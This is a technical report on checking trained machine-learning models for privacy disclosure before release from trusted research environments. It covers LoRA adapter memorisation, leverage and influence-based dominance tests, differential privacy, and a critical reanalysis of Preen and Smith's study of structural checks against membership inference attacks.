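A researcher may bring a general language model into a TRE and adapt it to clinical letters. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter, which the researcher can export as a separate file. For a grid of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains two thin grids whose product has the same shape. At a typical width, or rank, of 16, this adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights to the 16.8 million fixed ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the whole adapter has about 40 million weights.

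The checker then has to decide which parameters to count. The sensible choice is the 40 million added weights, because the original weights were fixed before the model entered the TRE and cannot contain anything about the TRE's patients. If the researcher has merged the adapter into the model, the file contains only 7 billion ordinary weights, and the checker needs the original model to work out what changed.

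Deciding what counts as a record is harder. Suppose the training data are 200,000 letters about 10,000 patients, averaging 500 tokens per letter. The adapter fails if the checker counts patients or letters, but passes if they count the 100 million tokens. Counting tokens makes some sense technically, since the model learns to predict each one. But output checkers treat related contributors as one, and on that principle all the letters about one patient are a single record.

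Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence test on LoRA adapters. On a small model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per added weight, depending on where the weights were. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.1 bits per weight in the layers that process each token position separately, but 2.0 in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. On a larger model, with about 410,000 added weights, the figures were 2.3 and 0.5. At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 40 million weights could hold about 10 megabytes. Tan and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the totals were still rising when training stopped.

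They also tested what an adapter stores when it learns a task. They planted secrets, such as eight-digit identifiers, among 2,000 training prompts and trained adapters by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. Adapters trained this way stored on average 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits if it appeared once in the training data, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. With 2.6 bits missing, the model would typically give the whole identifier about one time in six when prompted for it. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. It never generated any of the eight-digit identifiers, so it was never rewarded for one, and these adapters stored none of them. Every adapter had 2.2 million weights and was trained on the same 2,000 prompts, so the degrees-of-freedom check would reject them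 all, including those that had stored none of the secrets.

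## Dominance tests: measuring how much one record shapes a model

The minimum count, the degrees-of-freedom rule and the class disclosure check all have versions for models, but dominance does not. It is not among the three ideas from disclosure control that Preen and Smith list as applying to machine learning. The structural check in SACRO-ML, as documented in October 2025, can raise five warnings: one for degrees of freedom, one for small groups, two for class disclosure and one for risky training settings. It loads the TRE's ACRO settings, which include values for both dominance tests, but uses only the minimum count and the minimum residual degrees of freedom. Version 1.4.3, from January 2026, added accuracy-based measures to the check. The description of version 2.0.1 mentions structural attacks but doesn't list the tests, so a TRE should check which warnings appear in the reports from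 its own copy.

ACRO has the same gap for regressions, which, according to the *SACRO technical deliverables report*, it protects by checking residual degrees of freedom.

A dominance test for a table measures how much of a total comes from one or two firms. A model has no total, so the equivalent test would measure how much a prediction depends on one record. In linear regression, this dependence can be calculated exactly.

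### Leverage in linear regression

A linear regression's prediction for someone in its own data, known as the fitted value, is a weighted sum of everybody's recorded outcomes. The weight on the person's own outcome is their leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, as Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit General Linear Model* explains, and a high value means that the person's characteristics are far from the average. If X is the table of inputs and xᵢ is the row for person i, the leverage is

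hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

Leverage divides each fitted value into two parts:

fitted value = h × own outcome + (1 − h) × prediction from everyone else's records

Suppose someone earns £84,000, and a regression fitted without their record would predict £31,000 for them. If their record is included and has a leverage of 0.9, their fitted value is £78,700, only 6 per cent below their true income. With a leverage of 0.01, it is £31,530.

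Suppose a researcher has the incomes of 31 people, one of whom is a judge. The researcher fits a straight line with x = 1 for the judge and x = 0 for the other 30. The intercept, say £31,000, is the average income of the 30. The slope, say £53,000, is how much more the judge earns than that average. Adding the two published numbers gives the judge's exact income, £84,000. The judge's leverage is 1, even though the regression has 31 − 2 = 29 residual degrees of freedom, well above ACRO's minimum of 10.

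The leverages in a regression add up to the number of parameters. Here the judge has a leverage of 1 and the 30 others have 1/30 each, so the sum is 2. The residual degrees of freedom are therefore the sum of 1 − h over all records, where h is a record's leverage. The judge contributes nothing and the 30 others contribute 29/30 each, so the total is 29. The usual rule checks this total, which can be large even when one person's share of it is zero.

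The SACRO guide would stop this regression, because it tells checkers to reject any regression whose only explanatory variable is a yes-or-no one. If the researcher adds age as a second variable, that rule no longer applies. The regression still has 28 residual degrees of freedom and the judge still has a leverage of 1, so anyone who knows the judge's age can calculate the judge's income. A checker could catch this by counting the people in each category, but that does not help with a continuous variable. If 15 people are 29, another 15 are 31 and one is 90, a regression on age alone gives the 90-year-old a leverage of 0.99.

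Minitab marks a record as unusual if its leverage exceeds 0.99 or three times the average, whichever is lower. For 31 people and two parameters, the cut-off is 0.19. This cut-off is meant as a warning about data quality, and a TRE could reasonably set a higher one for privacy. At a leverage of 0.19, a person with the judge's income of £84,000 would have a fitted value of about £41,000, which is a poor estimate of their income.

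Statisticians have known about this risk since at least 2011. Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011), in *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, used a German survey of establishments to show that someone who could run regressions, but not see the data, could still uncover confidential values with commonly available background information. Ronning (2011) describes how a user can combine yes-or-no variables into a "strategic dummy variable". For example, region, industry and size might together pick out a single firm. Ronning also extends the analysis to several non-linear models, including logistic regression. Vogel, of the statistical office for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, argues that checkers need to examine every variable in a regression, because checking the number of observations is not enough. Bleninger and colleagues say that an agency can easily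 prevent such attacks once it knows about them. In a TRE, an accidental disclosure like the judge's is more likely than a deliberate attack.

A record with high leverage does not always change the model. The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* give a rule of thumb that influence is leverage multiplied by discrepancy, where discrepancy is how far the record's outcome is from the pattern in the other records. If the 90-year-old earns exactly what a line fitted to the other 30 people predicts, removing that record does not move the line.

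Membership inference depends on both factors. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) showed in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* that including a record in the training data lowers the squared error on it by roughly 2ε²h̄ / (n − p) on average, where ε is the record's distance from the true relationship, h̄ measures how unusual its inputs are, n is the number of records and p is the number of parameters. An attacker can exploit this drop in error, which is 90 times the typical size for a record with three times the typical ε and ten times the typical h̄. In a large dataset, doubling the number of records roughly halves the drop for every record.

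### Retraining and influence functions

A neural network has no exact formula like this, so the most direct test is the leave-one-out score, which requires retraining the network without the record and comparing the predictions. Even with Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of reusing models trained on random subsets, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, had to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times to measure how 1,500 records affected one another.

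*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) used random subsets to compare networks with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the records in each batch. When the experimenters gave 10 per cent of the records wrong labels, those records had consistently high influence in networks with batch normalisation and more varied influence in networks without it. A checker who only counted parameters would see little difference between the two designs.

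Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without any retraining. The calculation starts with the record's gradient, g, a list showing how quickly the error on that record changes as each parameter changes. It also uses a matrix H, which describes how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. The estimated increase in the record's error after its removal is

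gᵀH⁻¹g

This is large when a record pulls the parameters in a direction that few other records constrain. The Newton step is a variant that leaves the record out of H.

Both estimates can be compared with the exact answer in linear regression. In this invented example, a model trained without the record is always wrong by 10, and only the leverage differs:

| Leverage | Error when trained with the record | True increase in squared error on removal | Influence function | Newton step |
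|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 19 | 16.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 99 | 1.8 | 18 |

The estimates are good only when leverage is low. The influence function ranks the record with a leverage of 0.9 last, although the model's fit to that record depends most on the record being in the data. The model's error for the judge is exactly zero, so the influence function is zero too. A dominance test based on it would therefore fail to flag the judge's record, even though the judge is the one person whose income the regression reveals.

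For large networks, H is impractically large. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a million parameters would mean a trillion entries. Dorseuil and colleagues avoid this by applying the formulas only to the last layer of a network, which is a linear model whose inputs are the outputs of the earlier layers. They then checked whether the records that LiRA exposes had high scores. For each dataset, they trained 200 comparison models and identified the 1 per cent of records that LiRA classified correctly most often. The table shows the percentage of those records that were among the top 5 per cent on each score, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random selection.

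| Data and model | Final loss | Gradient size | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cell images, last layer trained | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Film reviews, whole network trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
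| House prices, linear regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |

The two last-layer scores are clearly useful for finding exposed records, and they are 1,000 to 10,000 times faster to calculate than training the 200 models. But on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, more than 60 per cent of the most exposed images ranked outside the top 5 per cent. The poor result for linear regression is surprising, because the theory fits best there. Perhaps a regression with few parameters and thousands of records hardly exposes anyone, which would make the ranking mostly noise.

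Dorseuil and colleagues also tried influence functions on whole networks in two of their settings. This version took longer and found fewer of the exposed records than the last-layer version. The last-layer scores were worse at finding the records most exposed to RMIA than those most exposed to LiRA, especially when the model predicted a quantity such as a price.

### Gradient size and loss during training

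A simpler score is the size of the record's gradient in the finished model, which takes one calculation per record and no large matrix. In the table, it usually does worse than the final loss, which is even simpler to calculate. The judge's regression suggests that this is because the error is close to zero once a model fits a record almost perfectly, and so is the gradient. The record may have changed the parameters a lot early in training, but its gradient in the finished model no longer shows this.

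*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the loss recorded after each pass through the training data. It scores each record by the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of its losses. Suppose the hospital trains a network for 100 passes, and for the first 40 it gives the 34-year-old woman with the rare disorder a 15 per cent chance of readmission. Her loss is then about 1.9. If the network memorises her outcome and predicts 90 per cent for the last 40 passes, her loss falls to 0.1, and her score is 1.8. The network might predict 60 per cent for the 80-year-old man with heart failure almost from the start. His loss would stay near 0.5 and his score near zero. A checker who looked for high final losses would pick him instead of her, because his final loss is higher.

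Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and LiRA identified 2,435 of them at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Of the 250 images with the highest scores, 92 per cent were among those 2,435. Ranking the images by final loss or gradient size instead gave about 20 per cent, and picking at random would have given about 10 per cent. Recording the losses added no measurable time to training unless it needed an extra pass through the images, which added about 20 per cent.

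These results look better than those for the last-layer scores, but Pollock and colleagues looked for images that LiRA exposed in one model, while Dorseuil and colleagues looked for records that LiRA tended to expose across many models. Pollock's networks also fitted more than 99 per cent of their training images, so the score might do less well on a model that memorises only a few records.

The score ranks records, but Pollock and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a cut-off. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* similarly criticises such methods for usually not producing reliable probabilities of disclosure. Someone also has to record the losses during training, because a checker cannot recover them from the finished file. TREs could require this in advance, since the training happens on their own computers.

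### Where the comparison with tables breaks down

The dominance rules assume that contributions are positive and add up to the published figure, but a record's influence on a model can be negative. Meeus and colleagues found that training on some records made the language model worse at predicting others. Large positive and negative influences can cancel out, so there is no meaningful total from which to calculate one record's share.

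The influences of separate records can't simply be added together either. Suppose two patients have identical records. Removing one may not change the model's prediction, because the model learns the same thing from the other, but removing both may change the prediction completely. Their combined influence is then much larger than the sum of their separate influences. For the same reason, which people a model exposes depends on who else is in the data. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that deleting the most vulnerable records often exposes new ones. Pollock and colleagues cite evidence that such deletions reduce the overall risk. Both can be true, but a TRE would still have to test the new model.

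A record's effect on a model also depends on the order of training, whereas a firm contributes the same amount to a table in any order. For example, suppose a model's single parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value it is trained on. It ends at 5 if the values are 0 and then 10, and at 2.5 if they are 10 and then 0. The record with the value 10 accounts for the whole of the final parameter in both cases, but its effect is twice as large when it comes last.

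Near-duplicates are the most serious problem because they can make a dominance test give the wrong answer. Meeus and colleagues trained their models on questions with short answers. Some records were unique, while others came in groups of five that shared a question but had answers differing by about one word. For each record, they divided the largest influence on the model's prediction by the second largest. This ratio, which they call the Top-1 Influence Margin, is about the closest measure in the research to a dominance ratio.

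| Type of record | Record's influence on its own prediction | Largest influence ÷ second largest | Similarity of generated answer to the true one (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 9.1 | 0.07 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.36 |

A rule that blocks a model when one record dominates a prediction would flag the unique records, but the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely. The same thing can happen without planted copies. In CIFAR-10, the team found that the prediction for one image depended as much on a nearly identical image (0.6681) as on the image itself (0.6680).

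Hospital data contain many near-duplicates because patients often return with the same conditions. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) points out that "without the record" can mean two things, depending on whether similar records remain in the data. Even unlimited retraining does not resolve this ambiguity. Output checking already handles this sensibly by counting related contributors as one. For a model, this means removing all of a patient's records at once and measuring the combined effect. This would not deal with similar records from different patients, but there the model may just have learned something about a group.

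### Differential privacy

Instead of searching for influential records afterwards, a researcher can limit every record's influence during training. Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set M of possible models,

Pr[A(S) is in M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in M] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, usually far below one divided by the number of records. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding or removing one patient can make any outcome of training at most 2.7 times as likely.

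This limits every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For a given patient, an attack amounts to a list of models for which the attacker would say "she was in the data". The true positive rate is the probability that training produces a model on this list when her record is included, and the false positive rate is the same probability without it. The first can therefore be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. Ignoring δ, the limits at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent are:

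| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Practically no limit |

LiRA's 8.4 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 models would be impossible under any epsilon below about 4.4. Researchers use the same reasoning to audit private training. If an attack exceeds what the claimed epsilon allows by more than chance could explain, the software or the mathematics contains a mistake.

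*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that the guarantee also limits memorisation for a broad class of measures. In the earlier example, 96 of 100 models predicted the woman's readmission when trained with her record, and 12 of 100 did so without it. Models trained without her record were therefore 22 times as likely to make the wrong prediction (88 against 4). If these frequencies were the true probabilities and δ were negligible, epsilon would have to be at least 3.1.

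#### How private training works

Neural networks usually learn in small steps, each based on a batch of records. The standard private version, DP-SGD, changes each step as follows:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient larger than a fixed cap down to the cap. This is known as clipping.
3. Add up the gradients.
4. Add random noise to the sum, in proportion to the cap.
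5. Use the result to update the parameters, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping limits the size of each gradient but not its share of the sum, so it does not work as a dominance rule on its own. Suppose a batch has 255 gradients of size 0.001 and one of size 1. With a cap of 1, clipping changes nothing. If all the gradients point in the same direction, the sum is 1.255, and the outlier supplies about 80 per cent of it. If the others partly cancel out, the outlier supplies even more.

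A cap of 0.001 would reduce the outlier's share to one part in 256, but the model could still reveal who was in the data. Suppose the model is a logistic regression in which the coefficient for the woman's rare disorder starts at zero. Nobody else has the disorder, so only her record can move that coefficient. A lower cap makes it move less, but any nonzero value still proves that she was in the data. Adding noise to every coefficient makes this one nonzero whether or not she was included.

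The noise has to be large enough to hide a record at the cap, so the cap affects accuracy. With a cap of 1 and noise of a similar size, the noise would be much larger than the combined gradients of the other 255 records, which add up to 0.255 at most. With a cap of 0.001, the noise could be about 0.001 per parameter, which is far less harmful. But this cap would also remove 99.9 per cent of the outlier's gradient, which might have been the model's only information about patients like her.

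#### The cost in accuracy

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the trade-off as provable guarantees in exchange for a less useful model. The loss of usefulness depends heavily on the amount of data. For a simple count, such as the number of readmitted patients in one leaf of a decision tree, a standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε patients in either direction. With ε = 1, the published count is typically off by one patient, which changes the readmission rate by 0.02 percentage points in a leaf of 5,000 patients and by 17 points in a leaf of 6.

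The same is true of neural networks, where common patterns survive the noise because many gradients point the same way. Predictions for rare patients lose the most accuracy, as Feldman's argument about one-off records would suggest. The total noise also grows with the size of the network, because the algorithm adds noise to every parameter. With a million parameters and noise of 0.001 in each, the overall size of the noise is about 1, roughly four times the largest possible sum of the 256 clipped gradients. Larger batches and more data reduce the problem.

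#### Criticism and replies

Preen and Smith cite research that identified several problems with differential privacy in practice and found that standard methods against overfitting often work better. Dorseuil and colleagues say that the usual calculations assume the worst case, which often leads developers to add too much noise or too little. A developer who wants an accurate model may also choose an epsilon of 8 or more, at which the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

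The calculated epsilon often overstates the risk because it assumes that a record reaches the cap at every step, whereas most records have smaller gradients. Pollock and colleagues cite work showing that many individual records in common benchmarks are much better protected than the standard calculation suggests. This is reassuring for typical patients, but the records that a dominance test is meant to find, those that keep reaching the cap, benefit least.

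A stronger reply is that methods against overfitting don't guarantee protection for any particular person. For example, the improvement Jebreel and Sánchez achieved with such methods is an average for one attack. A TRE that wants protection against future attacks needs to limit each record's influence. If it only wants to reduce the risk from known attacks, ordinary methods may be better, and it can test the results.

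Preen and Smith also object that differential privacy gives poor protection against class disclosure, because epsilon is multiplied by the size of the group. If ε = 1 for one patient, then ε = 10 for a group of 10, which allows the group's records to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. Defenders of differential privacy can answer that a model is supposed to learn about groups and couldn't usefully predict heart failure otherwise. But a TRE still has to prevent class disclosure, so it needs a separate check.

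The same multiplication applies to a patient with several records. If training protects each record with ε = 1 and a patient has 10 records, her ε is 10. A checker should therefore ask whether the stated ε covers a record or a person.

SACRO-ML can switch on private training automatically for some types of model. Researchers can also use it to check their epsilon against a limit in a settings file that only the TRE can change. Smith and colleagues describe the limit as a minimum, but a TRE needs to set a maximum, because a smaller epsilon gives more protection. The checker also needs the training code and settings, because epsilon describes the training method and nobody can calculate it from the finished weights.

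## How well table-style checks predict successful attacks

In the main direct comparison of structural checks with real attacks, Preen and Smith trained tree-based models with many different settings, applied the checks, attacked the models with LiRA and counted how often the checks and attacks agreed.

The models were single decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models, all predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Four of the six datasets covered 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 patients with heart failure, 583 people with and without liver disease, and 5,000 synthetic emergency-department records. The other two were public collections named "sick" and "mammography". For every combination of settings, Preen and Smith randomly split the data into three parts, ten times. They trained a model on the first part, measured its accuracy on the second, and used the third as the records that LiRA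 had to distinguish from the training records. Each attack used 100 comparison models, and they averaged the results over the ten splits.

The settings listed in the article give 14,400 combinations for random forests, 2,400 for single trees and 1,250 for XGBoost. The test of the structural checks covers 73,610 combinations of data, algorithm and settings. That is roughly the number four datasets would give, and the article's charts of these results show four datasets (intensive care, heart failure, liver and emergency). If the proportions stayed the same, about 80 per cent of the combinations were random forests, so the pooled results describe forests much better than single trees.

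### Two hypotheses

Preen and Smith tested two hypotheses. The first was that a model with no structural risk does not leak. Because this is a claim about safety, they would have rejected it after a single exception. The second was that a model with structural risk leaks. They allowed a few exceptions to this one because it is a claim about danger.

Their combined check flags a model only if it fails the degrees of freedom check, the minimum count check, and the version of the class disclosure check that ignores zeros. They counted a model as vulnerable if LiRA's score on it was not zero, and repeated the analysis with five different scores.

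The first hypothesis failed because 65 to 80 per cent of the models that the combined check did not flag were vulnerable, depending on the score. The second was much better supported. Only 0.65 to 7.3 per cent of the flagged models had a score of zero, so the check's precision (the share of flagged models that were vulnerable) was between 0.927 and 0.993. Its recall (the share of vulnerable models that it flagged) was between 0.461 and 0.514.

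The article does not state how many models the check flagged, but its percentages fit together only if the figure was about 41 per cent. Counting each combination as one model, the results per 1,000 models are roughly as follows, for the true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives:

| LiRA score | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero | 396 | 472 | 868 |
| Zero | 14 | 118 | 132 |
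| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

A TRE that used the check as a filter could reject 410 models without attacking them, but it would still have to attack the other 590, because most of them also had a non-zero score. Preen and Smith compare an unflagged model to a defendant whose case is "not proven", a verdict that some legal systems distinguish from innocence.

### Which check does the work

The article also gives results for each check separately. The shares of models flagged in this table are estimates worked out from those results:

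| Check | Models flagged (estimate) | Flagged models with a zero score | Unflagged models with a non-zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 43% | 4% | 80% |
| Minimum count | 87% | 11% | 71% |
| Class disclosure | 90% | 12% | 77% |
| Class disclosure, ignoring zeros | 60% | 9% | 81% |
| Combined | 41% | 3.5% | 80% |

The minimum-count check flagged nearly nine in ten models. Of the flagged models, 11 per cent had a score of zero, compared with 13 per cent of all models, so a checker could learn very little from a failure. Nor could a checker rely on a pass, since 71 per cent of the models that passed had a non-zero score.

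The combined check gave almost the same results as degrees of freedom alone, so nearly every model that failed the degrees-of-freedom check must also have failed the other two. The high precision therefore comes mainly from counting parameters. In a forest, the parameter count depends on the number of trees and how far each one grows, and the researcher controls both through the training settings.

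### A low bar for "vulnerable"

A precision of 0.965 is only about 0.1 above the base rate, since 868 of every 1,000 models had a non-zero score. A checker who rejected models at random would have had a precision of about 0.87, and one who rejected every model would have had the same precision with perfect recall.

The check was somewhat informative, flagging 46 per cent of the models with a non-zero score and 11 per cent of those with a score of zero. The article's charts also show that flagged models generally had higher scores, which is more useful to a checker than knowing only that a score was not zero.

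The bigger problem is that even a model that leaks nothing can have a non-zero score, because random guessing gives a true positive rate of about 1 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate. This definition therefore counts a model as vulnerable even if LiRA did worse on it than guessing would. The number of dangerous models among the 868 could be far smaller, and the published precision and recall do not show how many of those the check would catch.

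Small datasets make the scores coarser still. If the three parts of the liver data were equal, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would allow only a fifth of one false positive. SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.metrics* handles such cases by interpolation, estimating a value between the rates that the attack can achieve.

### The significance test

Preen and Smith's significance test compares each score with what random picks would achieve. Suppose an attack is tested on 200 training records and 200 other records, and is allowed to pick two of the others by mistake, which is 1 per cent of them. Random picks would have a 6.1 per cent chance of finding six or more training records before the second mistake, and a 3.4 per cent chance of finding seven or more. The attack therefore has to find at least seven for its result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

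Very few models reached this standard. Of about 73,600 combinations, 451 had a significant true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 97 at 0.1 per cent. When Preen and Smith set every non-significant score to zero and compared flagged with unflagged models again, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

This does not show that the check fails on seriously leaking models, because when more than 99 per cent of the scores are zero, the two groups will look alike whatever the remaining scores are. The article does not report how many of the 451 the check flagged, which would be the useful figure. Preen and Smith say that recall improves when they take significance into account, but not by how much. Their data and analysis code are public, so someone could work it out.

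The number of significant results is oddly small. Even if none of the 73,600 models leaked anything, a test at the 5 per cent level should give about 3,700 false alarms. A likely explanation is that the results were averaged over ten splits. An average of ten results varies much less than a single result, so it seldom reaches a threshold designed for a single result. The test also rounds the number of training records down.

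The other 99 per cent of models were therefore not necessarily safe. The test can also miss real exposure in a single attack. In the example with 400 records, suppose an attack identifies four patients with certainty and then guesses. It would find about six training records on average before its second mistake, and would find fewer than seven in over two-thirds of cases. A model that exposed only one patient would hardly ever produce a significant result.

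The article's printed formula for this test wrongly adds the probabilities of overlapping events, so a TRE should not copy it. For an attack on 200 training records and 200 others that finds two training records before its first mistake, the formula gives a probability slightly below zero, when the correct answer is about 25 per cent. Almost any better-than-average attack would count as significant under this formula, so the study's code probably calculates the probability differently.

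### The frequency difference

The gap between flagged and unflagged models did remain on another measure, the frequency difference (FDIF). FDIF ranks all the records by the attack's confidence that they were in the training data, then subtracts the share of training records at the bottom of the list from the share at the top. Random guessing gives zero on average.

The measure comes from an earlier project, GRAIMATTER, on which Preen and Smith both worked. The project's final report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), explains it with an attack on 100 training records and 100 others. The attack gives its highest score to ten training records and its lowest to ten of the others, and scores the remaining 180 at random. The area under the curve (AUC), a common average measure, is the probability that a training record scores higher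 than one of the others. Here it is 0.595, which is within the range that random guessing can easily produce, 0.38 to 0.62. But the frequency difference is 1, its maximum, because the top ten are all training records and none of the bottom ten are.

The result depends on how much of the list counts as the top and bottom. Ten records are 5 per cent of this list. If the top and bottom groups were each 10 per cent of the list, the attack would have scored half the records in each group at random, and the frequency difference would drop to about 0.5.

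Preen and Smith say that they used 2, 1 and 0.1 per cent, but the study probably used 20, 10 and 1 per cent, as the measures with the matching labels do in SACRO-ML's public code. In the liver data, 0.1 per cent would be a single record at each end. Random guessing would put a training record at the top and a record from outside the training data at the bottom a quarter of the time, so even a perfect result could not be significant. Yet most of the study's results on its narrowest version were significant.

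On that version, the frequency difference was significant for about 90 per cent of flagged models and a little over 55 per cent of unflagged ones, which is the best evidence in the study that the combined check detects something real. If the check flagged 410 of every 1,000 models, about 369 of those would have a significant result, and so would about 325 of the other 590. Its precision would be 0.90, against a base rate of 0.69, but it would still miss nearly half of the models with a significant result.

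A weak attack can also produce a significant result on this measure. When the top and bottom 20 per cent of 400 records are compared, a frequency difference of about 0.13 is enough. For example, 57 per cent of the top 80 records and 44 per cent of the bottom 80 might have been in the training data, which would not let anyone confidently name a patient. The notes in SACRO-ML's code suggest a stricter standard, under which an attack succeeds on some records if the result is significant and the difference is above 0.5.

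Even a large frequency difference may come entirely from the bottom of the list. If half of the top records were in the training data and none of the bottom ones were, the difference would be 0.5, although the attack had only identified people who were absent. Preen and Smith argue that attackers also value identifying absent people. An attacker usually has some records that they know were not in the data, such as invented ones, and can use them to judge whether the attack works. For most patients, however, being identified as present in a dataset matters far more than being identified as absent.

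### Predicting risk from the training settings

Preen and Smith also asked whether a researcher could avoid risky models before training any. GRAIMATTER had already tried this with 1,066,950 attack experiments on public health datasets. The models included decision trees, forests, XGBoost, logistic regression and support vector machines. The team used simpler attacks than LiRA, including a worst-case attack like the one in SACRO-ML.

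DARE UK reports that, for many random forest settings, the attack did no better than chance on one dataset (AUC 0.5) but perfectly distinguished training records from other records on another (AUC 1.0). This makes a list of safe settings hard to draw up, so the project advised TREs to attack the specific model that a researcher wants to release.

A second GRAIMATTER analysis gave more promising results. The team trained a program to predict from a forest's settings whether the forest would be vulnerable. Its weighted accuracy was 88 per cent when it learned from the heart-failure data and predicted results for the intensive-care data, and 89 per cent the other way round.

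Preen and Smith's later study helps reconcile these findings. The amount of leakage varies between datasets, but the order of the settings from safest to riskiest varies much less. They compared these orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau across pairs of datasets was 0.64 for single trees, 0.72 for forests and 0.67 for XGBoost. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.64 means that a setting that is riskier than another on one dataset has an 82 per cent chance of also being riskier on the second.

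They then used the intensive-care data to derive short rules for recognising the riskiest fifth of settings, and tried the rules on the other five datasets:

| Model | Average accuracy | Riskiest settings caught | Flagged settings that were among the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

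Only a fifth of the settings count as high-risk, so calling every setting low-risk would be right 80 per cent of the time. The other two columns are therefore more informative than accuracy. In the weakest result for single trees, on the heart-failure data, the rules would catch 172 of the 200 high-risk settings in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 81 others.

The rules mostly flag models that can grow large and fit small groups. One rule for XGBoost flags any model with more than 12 trees, more than three levels of splits and a minimum child weight of 3 or less. XGBoost's defaults (100 trees, six levels and a weight of 1) meet all three conditions. The scikit-learn defaults for single trees and forests also match high-risk rules, so a model trained with default settings will usually fall in the riskiest fifth.

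Avoiding those settings seldom made the models less useful. For single trees, the most accurate settings were outside the high-risk group on every dataset except heart failure, where avoiding the group lowered the model's AUC by 0.0011. For forests on the "sick" data, avoiding the group lowered the model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's by 0.13. Across all the XGBoost models, accuracy on new cases had little connection with how well the attack worked. A TRE could reasonably ask researchers who want to use high-risk settings to show why they need them.

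But "riskiest fifth" is relative, so every dataset has one, even if nothing leaks. The attack's AUC was never much above 0.5 against single trees trained on the mammography data, but it came close to 1 against forests trained on the intensive-care data. A setting ranked low-risk on the intensive-care data could therefore expose more people than one ranked high-risk on the mammography data.

In Preen and Smith's study, ranking the XGBoost settings by the gap between performance on training data and on new cases gave much the same order as the attack did, with a tau of 0.80. This gap is easy to calculate and requires no structural check. Preen and Smith did not report whether the structural checks add anything for a checker who already knows the gap.

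### Beyond small tables and trees

All six datasets were tables with thousands of records at most, apart from the mammography data, and every outcome had two categories. Preen and Smith cite earlier research showing that models with more possible outcomes are easier to attack, so a model that sorts patients into 50 diagnoses could behave differently. They did not test any form of dominance check. They also compared models rather than individual patients, so a checker who finds a leaf with three patients in it cannot tell from this study whether those three are the ones LiRA exposes.

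No independent team seems to have replicated these findings. The nearest follow-up is Preen and Smith's own. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (September 2026) extended the search for warning signs that take little compute to neural networks, using patterns in the weights rather than minimum counts or degrees of freedom.

One such pattern is the stable rank. A layer of a network stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squares of these amounts, divided by the largest square. If a layer stretches four directions equally, its stable rank is 4. If it stretches one direction by 10 and three others by 1, its stable rank is 103 ÷ 100, or 1.03. Random weights tend to spread their effect over many directions, and a high stable rank may mean that the network has spare capacity for memorising.

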